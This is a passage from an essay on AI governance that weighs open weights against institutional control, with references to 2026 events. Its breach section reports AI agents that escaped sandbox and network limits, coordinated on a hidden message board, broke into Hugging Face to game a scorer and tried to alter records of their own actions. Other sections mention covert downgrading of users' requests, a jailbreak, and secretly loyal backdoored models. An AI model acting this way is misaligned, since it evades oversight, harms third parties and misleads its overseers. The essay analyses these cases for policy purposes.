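The second half is much weaker, because who owns a system doesn't determine what it learns from. If anyone can pay a decentralised network for work, many customers will bring it narrow and selfish tasks, while a public laboratory could choose broad ones. Nobody can keep the conditions good after release either, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them for any purpose. In 2012 Goertzel and Joel Pitt listed nine ways to make an open-source AGI more likely to be friendly, including keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with a lot of human involvement. It is hard to see who would enforce that in a project anyone can copy. No decentralised project has produced a frontier model yet, so there is no direct evidence either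 way.

### Racing to the precipice

Institutionalists argue against extra builders partly because each one adds another chance of an accident, just as each extra actor in the unilateralist's curse adds another chance of a release. Competitors may also make one another more careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this effect.

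In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner, whose AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

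A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The temptation and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

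s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

If every team knows every capability, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, so a very close race between bitter rivals leaves almost no safety. In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the largest risks.

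These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when μ = 2, meaning that the range of capability is twice the head start a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
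| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger in every row of the table, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. This is weak support for secrecy, because most of the increase comes when teams learn their *own* capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly say that developers knew almost nothing about these, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now test their models constantly, and a disclosure rule would not change what they learn from those tests. A policy can realistically affect only whether teams also learn each other's capabilities, the step from the second column to the third. That step has a small effect here and sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78 per cent to 67 per cent. The model is therefore a weak objection to Kokotajlo's plan for publishing benchmark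 results.

It works better as an objection to releasing weights, provided that a release lets the second team catch up. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses 40 per cent safety, and if its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 10 per cent.

However, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

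The model also leaves out the main argument for openness. Each team chooses its own level of safety, and outsiders cannot find faults. If outside scrutiny revealed faults that the developer could easily fix, safety would rise without slowing development much. In real life, enmity can also change, and Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to reduce it. In the table, halving the enmity between five fully informed teams cuts the risk from 67 to 45 per cent, more than any change in what they know about one another. The model also assumes that teams cannot make binding agreements. The paper notes that, with enough trust, they could agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow.

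In the model, the failures of losing teams do no harm, so it doesn't capture the simpler institutionalist worry that any builder's system might escape. In July 2026, an unfinished system that had not won a race did escape.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools) could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' refusals for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of what followed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

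OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Agents got around both restrictions during training in May, when they began leaving one another notes on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team saw some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what it meant. Their repairs accidentally wiped the board, and testing resumed. Agents rebuilt the board on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

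Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring, contained it and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. By the time an alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained full administrator access to a cluster of machines there. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security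 team with discovering the activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun containing it when the two companies' teams made contact.

Hugging Face meanwhile needed help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial providers' frontier models blocked its first requests, because the logs contained real attack material and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. It says this did in hours what usually takes days, and kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials in-house. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

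OpenAI then asked for an outside investigation from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had at first said the agents were after the test's solutions, but according to Greenblatt, they had found a general way to cheat within four hours, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their own actions, though the investigators found no case of them altering the original transcripts. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

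The break-in gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to bypass. The company blames several things, including tasks that might have no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. It also found that an earlier training run had increasingly rewarded complex cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to try it.

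The outside investigation was narrow. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's text as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of its own inquiry. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents did that week, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them. The Decoder reported that before these findings came out in late August, METR had asked AI companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings.

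### What each side takes from it

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." He has some grounds for this. An outsider caught what OpenAI had missed, and the victim could investigate properly because it had a capable model that no provider could switch off.

But the outsider noticed because it was under attack, not because it had examined the model. OpenAI never meant to release that model, so a policy of publishing weights at launch would not have exposed it. Access to internal systems before release, as Kokotajlo proposes, might have exposed it. The investigators needed transcripts and staff cooperation, and they got both without anyone publishing the weights.

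An institutionalist would emphasize that OpenAI was able to end the breach. It stopped the test runs, deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and handed over the records. If the agents had come from a downloaded model, Hugging Face might never have learned who was running them, and other copies would still be in use. But OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in, even though its staff already had early signs of it. The breach supports the premise that an identifiable developer can stop its system, but only after harm has begun and when the agents are not good at hiding. With a more capable system, a developer might not have a week to respond.

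The refusals by commercial models also have an institutional remedy. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security customers. That should help Hugging Face next time, but it won't help a smaller firm that nobody has vetted.

Both sides can cite the scale of the episode. Most of the agents responsible had unusually large reasoning budgets, some far beyond what OpenAI's products allow. A company or a state could afford to run hundreds of such agents, but a hobbyist with a downloaded model could not. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

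This evidence gives Goertzel's claim mixed support. The cheating learned in training fits his view that early goals shape later conduct. But a large network of cooperating agents does not reliably correct its members. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another, sometimes after their own reasoning had included doubts about whether the attack was allowed.

### Calls to slow down, and the pauses

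*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter that Pachocki and Amodei signed, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. According to Fortune (2026), the other signatories included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The letter called only for the means to slow down, not yet for a slowdown.

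The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that the same laboratories had championed openness only days before. The two positions are compatible, at least for a while, because a company can favour publishing today's weights and also want to delay later systems.

Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, by early December he had published a second part with a five-part plan for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

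OpenAI had already shown some restraint. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the day before OpenAI admitted the breach, it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Altman said the breach itself had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's August account also mentions delays to its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In September the company paused training of its latest models again after further incidents and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. By late November it had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, according to thezvi's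 *AI #196*.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the apparent lull at the frontier to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement. This differs greatly from racing, where officials penalise drivers who ignore the flag. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, and its competitors were free to carry on.

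### Could restraint hold?

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the others, which is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter.

Open-weight developers, who work in more than one country, make this harder. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Chinese laboratories led in open weights for most of 2026 and describes new American releases in response. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta launched a closed frontier model in October and three days later published the weights of another model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. If the closed developers stopped for six months and the makers of Kimi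 kept up their pace, Kimi would pass the closed models about halfway through.

Whether Chinese developers could keep advancing during an American pause depends on where their progress comes from. In its July post, Anthropic argued that distillation can bring them to within a few months of the best American models but not level with them, and that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. If so, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too, because they would run out of better models to copy. If the followers rely mainly on their own research, a pause would let them take the lead. A steady lag of three or four months fits both accounts, and only a long pause would show which is right.

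Coordinating developers is still possible when some of them release their weights. The companies that train frontier open-weight models are few and well known, and they need large data centres, so a government could find Meta or Moonshot as easily as OpenAI. It could not find the people who take the published weights and improve them. In the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*, a post that criticises scenarios such as *AI 2027* for leaving out open models, one reader points out that about $4,500 of further training once made a very small model competitive with frontier models at mathematics. If another cheap method of that kind made a public model much more capable, a limit on giant training runs would not cover it. Each new release of weights also gives the people who modify public models a better starting point.

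The post argues that a slowdown could make open models more dangerous, because while careful developers wait, other people go on using the models they already have, some without safeguards and some deliberately giving the AI full autonomy. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a model a year behind would hardly matter, because by then an "army of superintelligences" would protect against it, though he said he was not confident of this. His reply assumes that the leading developers progress very fast, so it does not work for a slowdown, which would keep them from pulling that far ahead.

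Any agreement on pace would also need a way to check that companies were keeping it. In November, according to thezvi, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows progress without revealing how the company achieved it. Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing such figures could add to the danger in a race with no agreement, but companies that had agreed to slow down could hardly trust one another without them. However, base-model perplexity doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which comes later and is when OpenAI's agents first built their message board.

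## Concentration of power: whose, and by what route

Anyone who could make every AI developer keep to an agreed pace would have a great deal of power over them. Both camps say they fear concentrated power, but they tend to fear different holders of it, and a measure that restrains one holder can strengthen another. There are four main potential holders.

| Who might hold the power | How they would get it | Who raises the concern |
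|---|---|---|
| A few companies | They own most of the computing power, keep the best models for themselves and decide who may use the rest | Supporters of open weights, including the July letter's signatories |
| One government | It merges or takes over the leading developers, or uses its legal powers to decide who gets their models | Opponents of a single national project, and allies that depend on American models |
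| A faction inside a company or government | It replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse an order with AI that obeys only the faction | Researchers who study coups, and Kokotajlo |
| A rival authoritarian state | It trains, steals or copies an AGI and uses it to dominate other countries or repress its own people | Amodei, and American security officials |

Which of these worries a person most depends partly on where they live. For most of the world, the government that can cut off access to the best models is foreign, even if it is an ally. Fear of a rival state is the most common argument for giving one's own government control, and Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* describes it as Amodei's main worry. Openness does little to reduce that danger, because a rival state can keep its own AGI secret and download whatever others publish.

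### A company's power over its users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a safety document published with the model, that Fable would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. A researcher using Fable to build another AI would have got worse help on those requests. Within days Anthropic apologised, telling Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

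Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, took the episode as a warning. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and he describes many leaders of AI companies as thoughtful people facing hard problems. But he writes of Anthropic's policy, "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most important research only if they join one of a handful of companies or get its consent.

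The objection is fair, but Anthropic disclosed the practice itself, and criticism was enough to change it without anyone needing the weights. The weights would matter more if a company did the same thing without disclosing it, because nobody can secretly replace a model that someone has already downloaded.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested reversing the policy. The company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. He presented this as a way to slow AI's self-improvement, since the frontier would stop advancing. But it would stop only until someone else caught up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions.

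### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government showed a few days later that it had more power over Fable than the company did. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive, a type of order that normally restricts what American firms may supply to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to vetted security partners. The ban covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

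Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that only invited developers to show the government their strongest models before release.

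According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the danger, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting a model past its safeguards. The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company then tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

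If that is right, the order had almost no marginal benefit, because any foreigner it cut off could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. But it also says that government researchers at CAISI judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, after 19 days offline. In a letter seen by Reuters, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future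 ones. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

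The government also influenced companies without issuing orders. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. OpenAI complied with a similar request that month and limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although Altman said the process was not optimal. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could also have hindered Anthropic's planned share sale. A company in that position will probably agree to terms that a court might not have imposed.

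Institutionalists can say that the suspension proves one of their premises, because a public authority stopped a closed model within hours. It is much weaker evidence that such an authority will be accountable, because officials used a national-security power without publishing their evidence and ended the affair by private agreement. Anthropic made roughly this distinction. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

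*Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) argues that Anthropic had made the July letter's case on its own behalf, but this overstates the similarity. The letter's signatories warned against depending on a few closed models, whereas Anthropic objected to how the government had used a power that Anthropic wanted it to have. Anthropic's customers did, however, experience the single point of failure that the signatories described. Those who had built products on Fable lost access to the model overnight, whereas they would still have had their own copy if they had built on downloaded weights.

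Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. By August the British government was assessing what losing access to the best American models would cost the country, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

### One Western project or several

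A government that wanted more control than an export order gives it could merge the leading developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) evaluates whether this would be better than leaving several projects in place, considering racing, concentration of power and information security. Forethought, which researches how societies might handle very advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note and is open about its doubts.

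Merging Western AGI efforts into one project would end competition between the companies, which might otherwise neglect safety in order to be first. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other too, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

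Merging AGI development into one project could either reduce or intensify racing with China. Pooling all the West's computing power would speed up the American project and give it a bigger lead, and a country with a big lead can slow down at the most dangerous point and still stay ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own computing power or by trying to hold America back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to order a pause, however large the lead.

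Forethought is more confident that a single Western project would concentrate power. Nobody else would have both the expertise to notice the project's malpractice and a reason to expose it. Without competitors, the project would not need to sell its best systems early and cheaply, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the government, because a president could work with one project every day but has limited time for each of five companies. The project and the government would then be weaker checks on each other.

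**Information security.** Forethought thinks that merging AGI projects into one would make the model weights harder to steal but would also attract more serious attacks, sooner. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them, though a very large one would have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive, might still steal the weights. A merger would therefore protect them better against criminals and weaker states than against China, the rival it was meant to beat.

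Forethought's strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising AGI development would be good. Its best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power.

A well-designed project could reduce that danger. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, publish the project's risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought replies that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A monopoly could stop sharing its models without losing customers to a competitor, and the overseers who might object may by then depend on it.

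This is a good argument, but competition also depends on policy. Governments can permit or block mergers, and the Fable order shows that one department can shut down a competitor's best product in an evening. Several companies under one government can check one another better than they can check the government. Still, ending competition takes more visible steps. A minister would have to take over companies whose shareholders, staff and customers all had reasons to resist, while the head of a single project could quietly drop an internal rule.

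A competitor also can't check the leader if it falls too far behind. Forethought worries that a project that automated its own research could gain an advantage nobody could overcome. One way it lists to prevent this is to make the leader sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would be a limited form of openness, because the weights would go to a few rivals able to use them and not to the public.

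Some people think a merger will happen anyway, because training costs keep rising. Forethought answers that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs.

The note lists several ways its best guess could be wrong. It may be impossible to secure several projects, or to regulate them well. China might lack the chips to keep up. The most important uncertainty is how the danger of concentrated power compares with the danger of AI with the wrong goals. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from such AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people who work on the problem would put it. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept the whole analysis of power and still want a single project, if they thought it would be more careful.

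### Taking power from inside

Forethought also published the fullest account of how a faction might seize power, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It too advises against centralising unless other dangers require it, but both papers come from the same organisation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Davidson and colleagues start from the premise that a coup has always needed many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. AI that can do their work would remove the need for their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could exploit this. Openness would work better against some of these than others.

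A leader could openly build a force of AI systems loyal to himself. For example, a president with lawful command of the army might replace soldiers with machines that obey even his illegal orders. Early disclosure of whom the machines obey would let legislators and judges object before the force was large enough to matter. Releasing the weights would not help, because the army would still run its own version.

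An executive or spy at a developer could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves him at a critical moment. If the model later helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Openness helps most against this route, because the loyalty has to stay hidden. But the weights alone may not reveal it, just as they may not reveal other backdoors. Records of the training data and of who changed what would be more useful to an investigator. Inspecting the published model is also no help if the government or company uses a different version.

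A group could also keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than anyone who might stop it. Wide access to that AI would block this route, but the group would decide what to release, and it would withhold its strongest model unless someone else could enforce a rule requiring it to share.

Open weights also help plotters, because whoever has the weights can usually remove a model's refusals, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup. A closed developer can block particular uses of its models in a way that an open one cannot, as a dispute earlier in 2026 shows. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Bove reports that the department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". In June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rejected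 the company's request to change the designation, leaving the matter to the courts. A private company was acting as a check on its own government, and it suffered considerably for doing so. The Pentagon would not have needed permission to use a model it had downloaded, although it could also have looked for a more willing supplier.

### The dispute of August 2026

In mid-August the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. He described a future in which Anthropic and the US government alone decided who could use very powerful AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the podcast and had until recently been Trump's AI adviser, repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", that Anthropic frightens the government into making rules only Anthropic can easily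 follow. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*, Baker suggested that distributing AI widely might be a better answer to its dangers than concentrating it through regulation.

An Anthropic spokeswoman called the alleged remark "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. Nobody has produced a recording, so the remark is hearsay. The argument does not depend on it.

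Amodei answered in a post on X, which Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He called the choice between regulating AI and distributing it a false one. In his view, institutions can spread power as well as concentrate it; courts, for example, can protect a person against a company or a state. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage.

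He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but attributed this to scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers spend more on computing. He thought open-weight models help somewhat but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He wanted rules that address AI's dangers and constrain the largest companies while still allowing open weights.

Sacks was not persuaded. He compared the proposed regulator to the DMV, the state offices known for their queues, and predicted that American models would wait in line for approval while China's did not. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize."

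Both descriptions could be true of the same system, and warning about one danger does not reduce the other. Sacks's side also has to explain the Fable order, in which the administration he had advised took central control of a frontier model without any regulatory agency. A slow agency with published rules would have given Anthropic more protection than it got. Amodei has to show that the rules he supports bind large companies and spare small ones.

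### Regulatory capture and the actual thresholds

He cited two California bills. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk, apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

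If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the computing threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Universities and young companies do not spend that much on one model, and neither do some serious competitors. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its open-weight model of July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion parameters active at a time. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold.

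The charge of regulatory capture is weak as a description of SB 53, because the law puts its main burden on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few others, and spares competitors who might undercut them. A fixed computing threshold does cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run at the threshold will cost $35 million in four years, but the revenue test would still exempt small firms from the heavier duties.

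SB 53 may still not constrain the companies it targets much. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so the fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. Publishing a safety framework also costs such a company little. This example supports Amodei's claim that rules can exempt small firms more than it supports his claim that they can bind large ones.

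The charge of capture is stronger against the mandatory testing he proposed in July. The Tribune reports that he wants open-weight models tested as they approach the frontier. A rule based on capability cannot exempt small firms, because a model that helps someone make a virus is equally dangerous whatever the size of the firm that owns it. The exemption that answers the charge therefore has to be dropped for the most dangerous models. A challenger would also face the full rules as soon as it caught up, and waiting for approval would hurt a firm with one product more than a firm with ten.

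Any such rule is particularly difficult for open-weight developers, because strangers can modify the weights they publish. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for versions that other people had modified cheaply.

It matters who writes the rules as well as whom they cover. Amodei supports a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Brokers pay for FINRA and elect part of its board. After the Fable affair, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft an industry standard for the severity of jailbreaks, which it hoped would become a basis for systematic rules. One of the standard's four measures is how many kinds of attack a jailbreak makes possible. Any open-weight model whose refusals can be trained away would presumably score badly on this measure. The standard may be sensible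 and the drafters sincere, and Anthropic invited others to join, but leading closed developers are still proposing how the government should judge their competitors.

Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But a restaurant can open without billions of dollars and survive without being nearly as good as the best. In frontier AI, the cost of computing limits the number of competitors long before regulation does. This supports Amodei's point that scaling is the main cause of concentration, and also means that exempting small firms from the rules will not make many of them large.

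Amodei went further in September, saying in remarks that Rupar (2026) posted that the government and the public should have a stake in this technology. He said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building it.

### Do open weights spread power?

Releasing a model's weights gives everyone a copy, but it disperses power only if people can also afford the computers to run it and open models stay close to the best closed ones. Supporters of open weights often treat releasing a model and dispersing power as the same thing.

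David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that companies use talk of openness to entrench it. They divided an AI system into its models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. Openness makes a system easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but it mostly concerns the model. A few large firms still control the computing power, and most developers work with frameworks that came from Meta and Google. A company can gain from giving away a model because other people improve software that fits its own products.

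Events have since weakened part of this argument. In 2024 the best-known open-weight models came from Meta, and by 2026 most of the leading ones came from Chinese firms, so the power to make them had spread to another country. But the developers are still large or well-funded companies, and they still depend on chips.

Stored at one byte each, the 816 billion parameters of Meta's Muse Spark Open take up 816 gigabytes. A home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2 per cent of that. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes, enough for the parameters and some working memory. Renting one at the same $2 per chip-hour costs $16 an hour, so running the model all year would cost roughly $140,000.

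A university, a hospital or a medium-sized company can afford that. Individuals can share a server by paying a hosting firm, often very little. But then they depend on the firm, which can refuse to serve them, either by its own choice or because a government orders it to. They can choose another host, though, and moving the same model there is much easier than replacing a closed model that its only supplier has withdrawn.

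Open weights therefore give people some independence, but not power comparable to that of the largest firms. A customer with a copy can't lose it to an order like the one of 12 June, and competition from open models makes closed developers keep their prices down. But an AGI's holder could run copies of it as workers, so the holder's power would depend heavily on how many copies it could run. A university with one server and a company with 100,000 might have the same weights, but the company would have 100,000 times as much labour. That would cost the company about $14 billion a year, which only a few companies and states can afford.

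How much this matters depends on the kind of power. A small organisation might need only a few copies of a model to audit a government's budget, check a company's claims or secure its own network, so owning the weights is enough for those purposes. It would need far more copies to match a rival's research programme or an army's planning. Konwinski seems to accept this limit. He wants a public research commons with frontier-scale computing, which weights alone would not provide, and he grants that even a well-funded one would not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

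Open models have so far stayed within months of the closed frontier, which is close enough for most commercial uses to keep the leading developers' power in check. But if AI begins to do most AI research, a lag of a few months could mean as large a gap in ability as a lag of several years does now. Having the best open model might then offer little protection against whoever had the best model overall.

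Forethought's objection to checks inside a single project also applies to open release, because releasing weights is a policy that a company can reverse. Copies already downloaded would remain available, but they would become outdated. Publishing makes commercial sense for a firm that is behind, since it attracts users and pushes down the leaders' prices. If that firm took the lead, it would no longer have this reason to publish and would have an incentive to keep its next model closed.

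## The safeguards each position puts first

A company can publish one model's weights and keep the next model closed, or drop a promise to test carefully, so both camps want safeguards that still work when a developer's interests change. Institutionalists want to rely on people with authority over the developer, while supporters of open transparency prefer people who can act without its permission. Both also want developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

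### Testing and permission before release

Under a licensing rule, a developer submits a model to an authority before release. Testers try to get dangerous help out of it, with its safeguards on and off. The authority compares the results with a standard and approves the release, attaches conditions or refuses. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a version that would have kept a model off the market until it met the Department of Energy's criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before each release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

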